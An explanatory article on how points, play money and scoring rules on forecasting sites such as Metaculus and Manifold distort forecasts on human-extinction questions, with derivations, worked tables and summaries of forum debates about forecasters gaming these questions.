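# Reputation and play-money incentives on forecasting questions about extinction

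## Forecasting platforms and the extinction questions they ask

Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public assign probabilities to future events. Each platform combines the forecasts into one published figure and rewards accurate forecasters. Metaculus, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, rewards them mostly with points and a place on a leaderboard, while Manifold uses play money.

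Both sites carry questions about human extinction. In November 2017 a Metaculus user called jzima posted *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which stays open until 2 January 2100. The forecast was 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters, and still 1% in mid-November, with about 1,700.

If the answer to an extinction question is Yes, nobody will be left to receive the points or play money. Forecasters may therefore no longer do best by reporting what they believe, and a platform's figures are useful only if forecasters report honestly.

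### Points on Metaculus

A Metaculus forecaster uses a slider to set a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. The forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, or the question closes. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts into the *community prediction*, the main number on the page. This is a median, so a few extreme forecasts hardly move it, and it gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's hypothetical example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the other two.

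Once a question's answer is known, Metaculus scores the forecasts and adds the scores to its leaderboards. Every year it gives medals to people who place well on any of four leaderboards: two for accuracy, one for comments and one for writing questions. Forecasters can win cash only in tournaments, which tend to be short. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026, for example, has a prize pool of $5,000 and runs from late August to 1 January 2027.

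### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into points. One obvious rule awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who said 80% would get 0.8 points if the event occurred and 0.2 if it did not.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show why scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome fails to reward honesty. The honest forecast that a fair die will land on six is one in six, or about 17%, and it scores 0.72 on average. A forecaster who says 5% instead scores 0.95 on five of the faces and 0.05 on the sixth, which averages 0.80. A forecast of 0% averages 0.83.

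| Forecast for a six | Average score, naive rule | Average score, log rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.51 |

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score only if they report what they believe. The right-hand column uses one such rule, the *log score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. Everyone else scores below 0, and a forecaster who gave the outcome 0% scores minus infinity.

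The proof is short. Say a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected log score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of the expected score with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only where *p* equals *q*. The score rises below that point and falls above it, so the honest report is the best one. The expected score is a sum with one term for each outcome, and the proof assumes that the forecaster will receive the score in both.

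The log score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong.

Since people dislike scores that are always negative, Metaculus rescales the log score in two ways. One of these, the *Baseline score*, compares a forecast with a coin flip. On a Yes/No question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the outcome that happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecaster at 1% on the extinction question would score about +99 if humanity survives and −564 if it does not, though nobody would be alive to see the penalty.

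The *Peer score* compares forecasters with each other. Metaculus takes the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's and multiplies it by 100. The Peer scores on any one question add up to zero, so one person's score can rise only if someone else's falls. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander describes whether to reward absolute accuracy, relative accuracy or a mixture as one of two big design choices. Metaculus keeps separate leaderboards for absolute and relative accuracy.

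### From opening to resolution

A platform accepts forecasts or trades on a question from its *open date* until its *close date*. On the *resolution date*, someone enters the answer and the platform distributes the rewards. The close and resolution dates can be the same, as they are for the 2100 question, or far apart. For example, Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), where forecasters estimate when the last human will die, closes in 2250 and resolves in 2300.

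Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus. Besides Yes and No, they can choose Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear to determine the answer, or Annulled if the question rests on a false assumption or lacks a clear way to resolve it. Forecasters receive no score on Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

A forecaster's score on a question is an average over the whole time it was open. Metaculus gives the example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves that forecast standing on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Anyone who forecast on the 2100 question in 2017 has likewise been building up an average since then, but if humanity survives, Metaculus will not calculate it until 2100.

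### Play money on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market, where users buy and sell shares in outcomes instead of stating probabilities. Each Yes share pays 1 unit if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely expects to make 0.10 on each Yes share bought at 0.50, so they buy, which pushes the price up. When nobody expects to profit by moving the price further, it roughly summarizes what the traders believe, so people read a price of 0.60 as a probability of 60%.

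Manifold's play money is called *mana*, written M. According to Manifold, new users get M1,000 free and can buy more, but cannot convert any of it into cash. They can also earn up to M25 a day by making predictions on consecutive days, regardless of accuracy.

Manifold has so many small markets that finding someone to take the other side of a bet would be slow, so it uses an *automated market maker*, a program that always quotes a price. A trade is matched first with any limit orders, which are other users' standing offers at a price they have chosen, and then with the program.

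The program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two quantities constant. With equal weights, this keeps their product constant. For example, a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares gives a price of 50%. If a trader spends M10 on Yes, the program converts the M10 into 10 shares of each kind, since one Yes and one No together always pay M1, and the pool grows to 110 of each. The program then gives the trader Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader receives about 19 shares at an average price of M0.52, leaving about 91 in the pool, and the market price rises to roughly 55%. In a pool ten times the size, the same M10 would hardly change the price.

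Traders can buy and sell shares at the going price until the market closes, so they do not have to wait for the answer. The user who created the market decides how it resolves, and Manifold's moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

For a while Manifold also offered sweepstakes with cash prizes. In March 2025 it told its investors that it had shut them down because users found them confusing and looser American regulation had put established real-money exchanges such as Kalshi in a better position to compete. American sites first used play money to get around the law, but Manifold has now returned to it by choice.

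### How this differs from a cash bet

People who bet real money on whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 can only spend their winnings if it survives. Bettors who care about money therefore have a strong reason to bet against extinction, whatever the true odds are.

Points and mana give forecasters less reason to shade an extinction forecast down to protect a score, because they are worth little whatever happens. Other motives matter more. Some people want to be right, or want others to see that they were. Some care about the number itself, because they think the public underrates or exaggerates the danger. Manifold says play money works because traders compete for "social prestige" and a sense of progress. These motives don't guarantee honest forecasts, but they make the direction of any bias harder to guess than it would be with cash.

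Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, makes a respectable case that forecasting does not need money, based on 25 years in the business and an experiment he ran in the early 2000s. But no such experiment can settle what happens when one of the outcomes would kill the traders, because its traders lived to see the results.

Users of these sites know about the difficulty. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls" because many traders cannot benefit from a Yes resolution. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, also compares their prices to opinion polls and thinks they are not very informative. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, treated its question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* as something close to a poll from the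 start. The question was open from July to October 2022, with a notice that the site would not score the forecasts.

### The main extinction questions

Exact wording matters here, because small differences decide whether anyone could collect after a Yes.

The 2100 question covers extinction from any cause. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) sets its deadline relative to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The question lists a resolution date of 1 January 2036 even though nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but Metaculus warns that its listed resolution dates are often only approximate.

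The Ragnarök series deals mainly with catastrophes short of extinction. Its main question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers a fall of that size within any five-year period. Each follow-up question concerns whether one kind of disaster, such as a climate disaster or an AI catastrophe, would cut the population by 95% or more. Most forecasters would survive a 10% fall and could receive their scores, but after a 95% fall Metaculus might not be running, even though some people would still be alive.

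A question by lbiii (2024) resolves Yes if AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, so it covers near-extinction as well as extinction.

| Metaculus question | Opened | Closes | Resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before 2100 | 12 Nov 2017 | 2 Jan 2100 | 2 Jan 2100 |
| Ragnarök: 10% fall within five years, by 2100 | 11 Oct 2018 | 1 Jan 2100 | 2 Jan 2100 |
| Date of the last human death, if AI causes extinction before 2300 | 21 Apr 2022 | 1 Jan 2250 | 1 Jan 2300 |
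| Extinction five years after AGI | 22 Jul 2024 | 1 Jan 2036 | 1 Jan 2036 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people because of AI, before 2100 | 11 Aug 2024 | 1 Jan 2100 | 1 Jul 2100 |

Manifold's best-known extinction markets have a much nearer deadline. One, created by the user Martin Randall, is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Manifold also has a market on extinction from any cause, which resolves No if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. It uses Metaculus's definition of a human, which is a biological creature descended through live births from humans alive around 2000, or able to have children with them. AIs and "ems" (minds copied from human brains into computers) do not count.

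One commenter on the market spotted a loophole in that definition. If every human had moved into a computer by 2030, the right answer would be Yes, and those who had bet on it could still collect their mana if Manifold was still running.

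## What a scoring rule rewards when one outcome is never scored

The proof that the log score rewards honesty fails on an extinction question because forecasters are never scored if extinction occurs. The best report on such a question follows from a few lines of algebra and is the same for every proper scoring rule.

### The best report when the outcomes count unequally

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the probability that they report (in the earlier proof the two letters stood the other way round). Write *S*(*q*, Yes) for the score that a report of *q* earns if the answer is Yes, and *S*(*q*, No) for what it earns if the answer is No. Suppose that the forecaster values each point at *w* if the answer is Yes and at *v* if it is No. They then want to maximize

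*p* · *w* · *S*(*q*, Yes) + (1 − *p*) · *v* · *S*(*q*, No).

With *w* and *v* both equal to 1, this is the ordinary expected score. Otherwise the two multipliers, *pw* and (1 − *p*)*v*, need not add up to 1. Dividing both by their total fixes that and doesn't change which *q* is best. The expression is now the expected score of an imaginary forecaster who values points equally in both outcomes and whose belief is *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*v*). Under a strictly proper rule, where honesty is the only best report and never merely ties with another, the imaginary forecaster reports that belief. The real one should therefore report

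*q*\* = *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*v*).

If *w* equals *v*, they cancel and the best report is the forecaster's true belief, *p*. If *w* is smaller than *v*, the best report is lower than *p*. The drop is easier to see in odds, because the formula multiplies the odds by *w*/*v*. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster who cares half as much about points after a Yes as after a No reports odds of 1 to 18, or 5.3%, and one who cares a tenth as much reports 1 to 90, or 1.1%.

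Extinction is an *uncollectable outcome*, one after which the forecaster cannot receive or enjoy the reward for predicting it. So *w* is zero, and the best report is zero whatever *p* is. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% should both enter the lowest number the site accepts. If everyone did this, the published figure would carry no information about what anyone believed.

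The bias can also be upward. Suppose a question asks whether doctors will have found a way to stop aging by 2100, and a 60-year-old forecaster expects to be alive then only if they have. In this case *v* is zero, and the best report is 100%. The direction of the bias depends on which outcome leaves the forecaster alive to be scored, not on whether the event is good or bad.

For catastrophes short of extinction, the incentive problem depends on how many people would survive. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 10% chance and expects to be as likely as anyone else to survive it. If it would kill 10% of people, they have a 90% chance of seeing their score after a Yes, so *w* is 0.9 of *v* and the best report is 9.1%. If it would kill 95%, *w* is at most 0.05 of *v* and the best report is at most about 0.6%. The best report is lower still because survivors of such a disaster would care less about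 a leaderboard. The incentive problem is slight for the main Ragnarök question, on a 10% fall in population, and nearly as bad for a 95% fall as for extinction.

Metaculus's question about the date of the last human death, if AI causes extinction before 2300, is an odd case because it can be scored only if everyone is dead. No forecaster could collect points for any answer, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and no report is better than any other. About 70 people have still answered it, for reasons other than points, and Metaculus has shown a median of February 2046.

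### Why a different rule would not help

The derivation relied only on the log score being strictly proper, so the result holds for any other strictly proper rule. The Brier score, the best-known alternative, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster with weights *w* and *v* wants to minimize *pw*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*vq*², and the minimum is at the same *q*\*.

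A platform could instead multiply the Yes score by *v*/*w* to make up for forecasters valuing it less, and honest forecasting would again be the best strategy. For a disaster that kills 10% of people, the multiplier is only 1.11. For extinction, *w* is zero, so no multiplier is large enough. The same problem came up in an online discussion of forecasting sites. For long-dated questions, one commenter suggested an exchange rate between present and future play money, so that $10 today could back a $100 bet in 2050. Another asked whether the inflation rate wouldn't be infinite if AI had wiped everyone out by then.

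### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral in points, meaning that they value 10 points for certain the same as a 50% chance of 20. It also assumes that they care only about points. A forecaster who wanted to alarm or calm the public would report a different probability.

Risk attitudes matter little for extinction questions. When both outcomes count, a risk-averse forecaster moves their report toward 50%, where the Baseline score is 0 either way, so someone who believed 1% would report slightly more. But when only survival counts, the forecaster has just one score to consider. It rises as *q* falls, so they report zero whatever their attitude to risk.

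The assumption about points is shakier, because people's rewards from a platform are often not proportional to their points. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found such problems on ordinary questions, where everyone expects to survive. The scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was not proper, and Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities because only the top few places earned money. A forecaster who needs to finish near the top does better with bold forecasts that might prove right than with sound ones that would leave them outside the prizes.

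Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score across all questions. It calls this method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The organizer of a small paid forecasting experiment that used the log score conceded that a proper rule does not make the whole system proper, because participants also care about things like their online reputation. Extinction is an extreme case of this problem. The Metaculus rule is sound, but forecasters could not use any score they earned for predicting extinction correctly.

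### What shading is worth in points

Suppose someone believes humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct by 2100. The lowest probability they can report on Metaculus is 0.1%.

A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10% and reports it honestly gets a Baseline score of +84.8 if humanity survives and −232 if it does not. If they report 0.1% instead, the two scores are +99.9 and −897, which Metaculus lists as the best and worst possible on a Yes/No question. The lower report therefore scores 15 points higher whenever anyone is left to look up the score. If the forecaster could receive their score in both outcomes, their expected score would be +53.1 with the honest report and +0.2 with the low one, a loss of about 53 points.

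| Belief | Baseline score after survival, honest report | Gain after survival from reporting 0.1% | Expected loss from reporting 0.1% if both outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 92.6 | 7.3 | 21.3 |
| 10% | 84.8 | 15.1 | 52.9 |
| 30% | 48.5 | 51.3 | 210.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 99.9 | 398.4 |

The average Baseline score on Yes/No questions that had resolved by November 2023 was +13, so a forecaster who shades a forecast from 10% to 0.1% gains about as much as from answering one more ordinary question.

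The incentive to understate the risk grows with the forecaster's own estimate. At low probabilities, forecasters gain about one and a half points for every percentage point they take off. Someone who believes 1% gains only 1.3 points, which is hardly worth the effort, while someone who believes 50% gains almost 100. If forecasters did respond to this incentive, the people most worried about extinction would understate their estimates the most, and the published number would fail to reflect their views.

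When probabilities are near zero, the score gives forecasters little incentive to report exactly what they believe, even if they would be scored whether or not extinction happens. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of human extinction is 1%. Reporting 2% doubles the stated risk but lowers their expected score by less than half a point. Reporting 0.5% lowers it by about 0.3 points. A preference for round numbers or a wish to make a statement could easily outweigh such small losses. The community prediction on the 2100 question has stood at about 1%, in the range where the score influences forecasts least.

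### The Peer score

Scoring forecasters against each other might look like a way out, since a forecaster who says 0.1% would then have to beat other people who say 0.1%. It is not one. Call everybody else's average log score *A* if the answer is Yes and *B* if it is No. The forecaster now maximizes

*p* · *w* · (*S*(*q*, Yes) − *A*) + (1 − *p*) · *v* · (*S*(*q*, No) − *B*).

Neither *A* nor *B* depends on *q*, so they change the forecaster's score but not the report that maximizes it, *q*\*. When *w* is zero, the best report is still zero.

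The Peer score uses natural logarithms, while the Baseline score uses logarithms to base 2, so Peer numbers are smaller. If humanity survives, someone who believes the risk is 10% gains 10.4 Peer points by reporting 0.1% instead, and someone who believes it is 1% gains 0.9. But 10 points count for more on the Peer scale, where the median score on Yes/No and multiple-choice questions was only +2 as of November 2023.

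A forecaster who reports a lower probability of extinction than they believe gains the same number of points if humanity survives, whatever the others report. Suppose everybody on a question believes 10%. If they all report it, they all get a Peer score of 0. If they all report 0.1%, they all get 0 again, but the published figure is now 100 times lower than what they believe. Anyone who alone went back to reporting 10% would lose 10.4 points if humanity survived. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to shade their forecast, even though the group gains nothing when they all do it.

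Until late 2023, Metaculus's main score was an older points system that combined a comparison against a fixed baseline with a comparison against other forecasters. Both parts have their optimum at *q*\*, so the combination does too. The Metaculus users discussed below were arguing about these older points.

### The argument over the 2100 question

One Metaculus user commented that "the optimal strategy on this question should be to assign the lowest possible probability". The commenter reasoned that if humanity still existed in 2100, the forecaster would earn the maximum points, and if it didn't, nobody would be interested in the outcome. The commenter then described the remark as pseudo-humorous.

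In two threads between 2020 and 2022, users of the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, disagreed about whether such remarks were jokes. Linch Zhang, who quoted the comment there, was one of the most active forecasters on Metaculus in the summer of 2020 and had taken questions from other forum users that August in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (2020).

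Zhang was suspicious of Metaculus's figures on existential risk because, in Zhang's view, forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions and got terrible feedback. Some had joked about betting low because they would get no score if everybody was dead, and Zhang hoped that they *were* joking. A second very active user agreed with nearly all of this but thought that several of them meant it. That user hoped to be wrong, but believed they cared more about feeling smart for gaming the system than about the possible consequences of an inaccurate forecast. A later forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, repeats Zhang's reasons in a survey of forecasts.

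Neither could count the people who were gaming the question. At the time, the site did not accept forecasts below 1%, so a forecaster who believed the risk was 1% or less entered the same number as one who believed it was 30% but was playing for points. The current limit of 0.1% separates these two groups a little better, but it still doesn't distinguish people playing for points from the many who sincerely think the risk is negligible.

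Zhang quoted the "optimal strategy" comment in the second thread as a warning. Zhang thought that at least some forecasters took such remarks seriously, or were flippant about getting long-range questions right for other reasons, and advised readers not to defer to Metaculus blindly. Zhang also offered the counterargument that Metaculus's errors are easy to see because it publishes its forecasts as numbers anyone can check, and that other sources may have larger errors that nobody notices. Zhang took this point seriously but did not find it decisive.

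### Will anyone collect in 2100?

Another forum user replied that the supposedly optimal strategy had only a tiny expected benefit, because by 2100, almost certainly, either the forecaster would be dead, Metaculus would be gone, or the points would no longer matter to them. The user argued that even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh that benefit.

After someone objected that "virtually certain" was too strong, a commenter in the thread gave Metaculus a 6% chance of existing in 2100, based on what they called anthropic reasoning. This presumably means estimating how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. Under one such rule, a 5-year-old website has a 5 in 85 chance, or about 6%, of lasting another 80 years. Based on life tables, a forecaster had about a 1% chance of being alive in 2100. If both happened, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the forecaster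 would still care, which also required them to remember the forecast and be well enough to understand it. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about one in 10,000.

The multiplication treats the survival of the site and the survival of the forecaster as independent. One person replied that the chance of being alive should be somewhat higher, because large developments would affect many things together. A great advance in medicine, for example, would keep a whole generation of forecasters alive. This is a fair objection to the 1%, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make any difference, as a small extension of the formula shows.

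### Adding a motive to be accurate

Suppose a forecaster has two motives. They want to be accurate, and they feel this now, while making the forecast, so it applies equally to both outcomes. Give it the weight *h*. They also want points, which they can enjoy only if humanity survives. Give that the weight *g*, already reduced for the chance that they will be dead or indifferent by the time the points arrive. A good score then counts for *h* if the answer is Yes and for *h* + *g* if it is No. Putting these in place of *w* and *v* gives

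*q*\* = *hp* / (*hp* + (*h* + *g*)(1 − *p*)).

In terms of odds, the forecaster divides what they believe by 1 + *g*/*h*. Only the ratio of the two motives matters.

| Points motive compared with accuracy motive (*g*/*h*) | Best report, belief 1% | Best report, belief 10% | Best report, belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1/100 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 49.8% |
| 1/10 | 0.91% | 9.2% | 47.6% |
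| 1 | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% (the limit) | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% (the limit) | 0.11% | 1.0% |

If a forecaster cares as much about points as about accuracy, and has a one in 10,000 chance of enjoying the points, then *g* is *h*/10,000 and someone who believes 10% reports 9.999%. If the chance is one in 100, they report 9.9%. With a one in 10,000 chance, they would report 5.3% only if they cared about points 10,000 times as much as about accuracy.

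The user who made the original reply allowed that some people would take great pleasure in being able to say, 80 years on, that they had given humanity a 99% chance. This pleasure belongs in *g* along with the points, and it does not depend on Metaculus still existing. But the forecaster must still be alive to enjoy it, and on the thread's figures the chance of that is one in 100. Even for someone who values the boast as much as accuracy, the reported probability of extinction therefore falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

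This seems to answer the concern about the calculating forecaster, who shades in order to collect in 2100, because there is almost nothing to collect. It does not address the people the second active user had in mind, who enjoy having found a trick in the scoring system or want to look clever or sensible to others. They get that satisfaction today, so life tables don't weaken their incentive. In the formula, their satisfaction pushes the report down just as *g* does, but at full strength instead of one ten-thousandth of it. The algebra can't show how common such people are among Metaculus's users.

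### Shorter questions

The user who dismissed the strategy for 2100 thought it might have some force on questions with a shorter horizon, and the formula supports this. One example is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which Metaculus has shown at 2%. If AGI comes soon, the question will resolve decades before 2100, while most of the people now forecasting on it could still be alive. Suppose, for illustration, that if humanity survives, a forecaster has a 95% chance of being alive, the site has a 60% chance of still running, and the forecaster has a 50% chance of still caring. The chance that all three hold is about 29%, roughly 3,000 times the estimate for 2100.

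A forecaster who cares equally about points and accuracy would then report 8% where they believe 10%, and 1.6% where they believe 2%. Both cuts are well within the noise of any such forecast. But a forecaster who cares ten times as much about points as about accuracy would report 2.8% where they believe 10%. On the 2100 question, the same person would report 9.99%.

The extinction questions with the best feedback also have the worst incentives. A deadline within a few years lets forecasters learn from their mistakes if they survive, and it makes the points matter to them. But extinction is never scored, so the more the points matter, the more reason forecasters have to bet on survival whatever they believe. The 2100 question mostly avoids this problem because points awarded so far in the future are worth almost nothing to forecasters.

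### Carelessness

When points are worthless, people may also put little effort into their forecasts. The best report depends only on the ratio of *g* to *h*, so it is the same for someone who cares a great deal about accuracy and hardly at all about points as for someone who cares a little about accuracy and practically not at all about points. Both report what they believe, but the second may have spent only 20 seconds forming that belief.

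Zhang's complaint that forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions seems a more serious worry than gaming, at least for 2100. Zhang's evidence was a comment Zhang had written, which was not especially insightful by EA Forum standards but had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%. People who had thought hard about a question would not move so readily. Zhang added that forecasters had little training in estimating low probabilities, partly because the limits then in force kept them from entering any.

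*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) also argues that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Both problems affect honest forecasters too, since a forecaster who will never learn whether they were right cannot improve.

Unlike gaming, carelessness doesn't bias forecasts in an obvious direction. A forecaster in a hurry might copy the community prediction, pick a round number like 1% or 5%, or go by whatever they last read about AI. A lack of incentive therefore mainly makes the published figure unreliable, whereas an incentive to shade forecasts downward would make it too low.

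### Honesty as a norm

Metaculus has not tried to fix the score for these questions. It says it encourages forecasters to predict their true beliefs when something like extinction biases the incentives. It also tells anyone who wants the best expected score on any question to "predict exactly what you believe." That advice is wrong for maximizing points on an extinction question, but it is good for anyone who cares even slightly about accuracy.

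Metaculus cannot change *w*, but it can influence *h*, how much its forecasters care about getting the answer right. On the 2100 question, *g* is so small that *h* does not need to be large, so an appeal to honesty may be enough, even if it seems weak compared with a scoring rule.

The forum user who doubted the optimal strategy also wanted to treat gaming as defection, at least where the answer has social value. In game theory, a player defects by taking a private gain at the expense of a shared one. The user wrote that people should feel bad about maximizing their points when this conflicts with accuracy. The user was uneasy about discussing the strategy at all, because doing so could bring it to the attention of forecasters who had never thought of it. It could also give the impression that everyone else was already using it, which would weaken the norm of honest forecasting among those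 who still followed it.

The community prediction is a median, so a lone defector does almost no harm. If a tenth of the forecasters on a question, drawn evenly from people of all opinions, switch to 0.1%, the median drops to the forecast that used to be at about the 44th percentile. Defectors whose honest forecast was already below the median don't move it. But people with high estimates are the most tempted to defect, and if the same tenth all come from the upper half, the median drops to the old 40th percentile. If a fifth of all forecasters switch, all from the upper half, it drops to the 30th. These figures ignore the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts.

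## When questions close, resolve and count

When a forecaster is rewarded for a question depends on four dates: the day of the event, the close date, the resolution date and the date when the score counts toward a medal, which can be years later. If humanity went extinct in 2040, the other three dates for the 2100 question would all fall at least 60 years after the last forecaster died.

### Closing a question early

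Closing an extinction question long before the danger arrives would not restore the incentive to be honest. Everyone would have to commit to a forecast while they are alive, but the score would still depend on the answer. If a new question on extinction by 2100 took forecasts for a single day, someone who believed the risk was 10% would still score 15 more Baseline points after survival by entering 0.1% instead.

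Metaculus's question about the date of the last human death closes in 2250 and resolves in 2300. If AI killed everyone in 2270, the forecasts would have been final for 20 years, but there would be nobody to score them. If humanity reached 2300, Metaculus would presumably annul the question. The middle half of the community prediction runs from late 2032 to early 2101, long before the question closes.

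A platform has to reward forecasters before the outcome is known if it wants to reward them while they are alive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that traders in a market on something 50 or 100 years away can take their profit before the event. A platform could also resolve a question to later forecasts instead of the outcome.

### Why an early Yes earns only part of a score

Metaculus used to advise question writers to close a question half to two-thirds of the way to its resolution date, because of how its scoring worked. In October 2016 it began averaging scores over time. According to Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), this rewards people for being right early and for as long as possible, instead of "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". The drawback was that a last-minute forecast had very little effect.

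When a question resolves early, Metaculus still averages a forecaster's score over the full period the question was due to run, counting the time after resolution as zero. It calls this *score truncation*. For example, if a question is due to run for 80 years and the event happens in year 20, the question resolves Yes. A forecaster who said 90% throughout has a Baseline score of +84.8 for each of the first 20 years and 0 for each of the remaining 60, which averages +21.

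| Forecast held throughout | Event in year 20, with truncation | Event in year 20, without truncation | No event in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −224 | −897 | +99.9 |
| 10% | −58 | −232 | +84.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +21 | +84.8 | −232 |

This seems unfair to the person who said 90% and was right. New users complained about small scores often enough that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ.

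The reason for truncation is easier to see if each year is treated as a separate question worth one-eightieth of the total. A forecast standing in year 5 earns one-eightieth of the Yes score if the event happens later, and one-eightieth of the No score if it never happens. Since the two outcomes count equally, forecasters do best to report honestly. Without truncation, Metaculus would divide by 20 after a Yes in year 20 and by 80 after a No, so year 5 would count four times as much after a Yes. By the formula for *q*\*, this multiplies the best odds to report by four. Someone who believed the event had a 10% chance of happening in year 20, and no chance at any other time, would do best to report 31% until then and the minimum afterward.

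Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Without truncation, forecasters could game it by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. For the same reason, Metaculus does not backdate a question's close date when the timing of the event affects the answer.

Truncation gives Yes and No outcomes equal weight in the score, but it makes no difference to the forecaster if the event in year 20 is extinction. Year 5 counts for one-eightieth of the score after a No, but it is worth nothing to the forecaster after a Yes, because the forecaster is dead. Someone who cares only about points therefore does best by reporting 0.1% in all 80 years.

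### A rule that pays too much for an early Yes

Good Judgment Open and several other sites built by the company Cultivate Labs used a rule without this correction. Sempere and Lawsen call this rule the participation-rate weighted Brier score. It averages a forecaster's Brier score over the life of the question and weights the average by the share of that time for which they had a forecast standing. The flaw is that the question's life is counted only until it resolves. If a question due to run for 100 days resolves after 10, someone who had a forecast standing throughout those 10 days gets credit for 100% participation, not 10%.

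Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 5 is that this rule is not proper and that the incentive to misreport is practically unbounded. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The forecaster reports *q* for the first two weeks and zero afterward. A lower Brier score is better, so they want to minimize

0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*².

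The first term is the penalty after a Yes, at full weight. The second is the penalty after a No, when the first two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%.

In general the best report is *t*/(*t* + *i*), where *t* is the true probability and *i* is the probability of a No multiplied by the fraction of the question's life that has passed by the time of a Yes. As that fraction shrinks, the best report approaches 100%. Sempere and Lawsen also work out the case of a forecaster who assigns a 1% probability to a two-year question that could resolve Yes only on the first day. They mistakenly get 99.86%, but their formula gives about 88%, which is still a very large distortion.

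As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The early forecasts were too high, as the theory predicts, though they doubt anyone inflated them on purpose. One question is weak evidence, since forecasters could simply have overestimated the chance that he would leave office.

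Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the forecasting program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for its Superforecasters, people it selects for their strong records, does use a proper rule.

It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule since. BenRoesch, a Cultivate Labs developer, replied to an online post about these incentive problems, defending scoring people relative to the crowd and sharing the worry about prizes for the top few, but announced no change to how early resolutions count. As a simple fix, Sempere and Lawsen recommend multiplying the score by the fraction of the question's planned life that had passed, and they note that Metaculus already does this.

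### When nobody can enjoy the early Yes

Good Judgment Open's scoring pushes forecasts up only if forecasters value the extra points they get after an early Yes. To find the odds that score best, divide the forecaster's true odds by the fraction of the question's life that has passed, then multiply by the chance that the forecaster will survive a Yes to receive the points. In the two-week example, the division raises the odds 26-fold, so a 1 in 26 chance of surviving would cancel the increase. For an extinction question that chance is zero, so the best report drops from 74% to the lowest number the site accepts.

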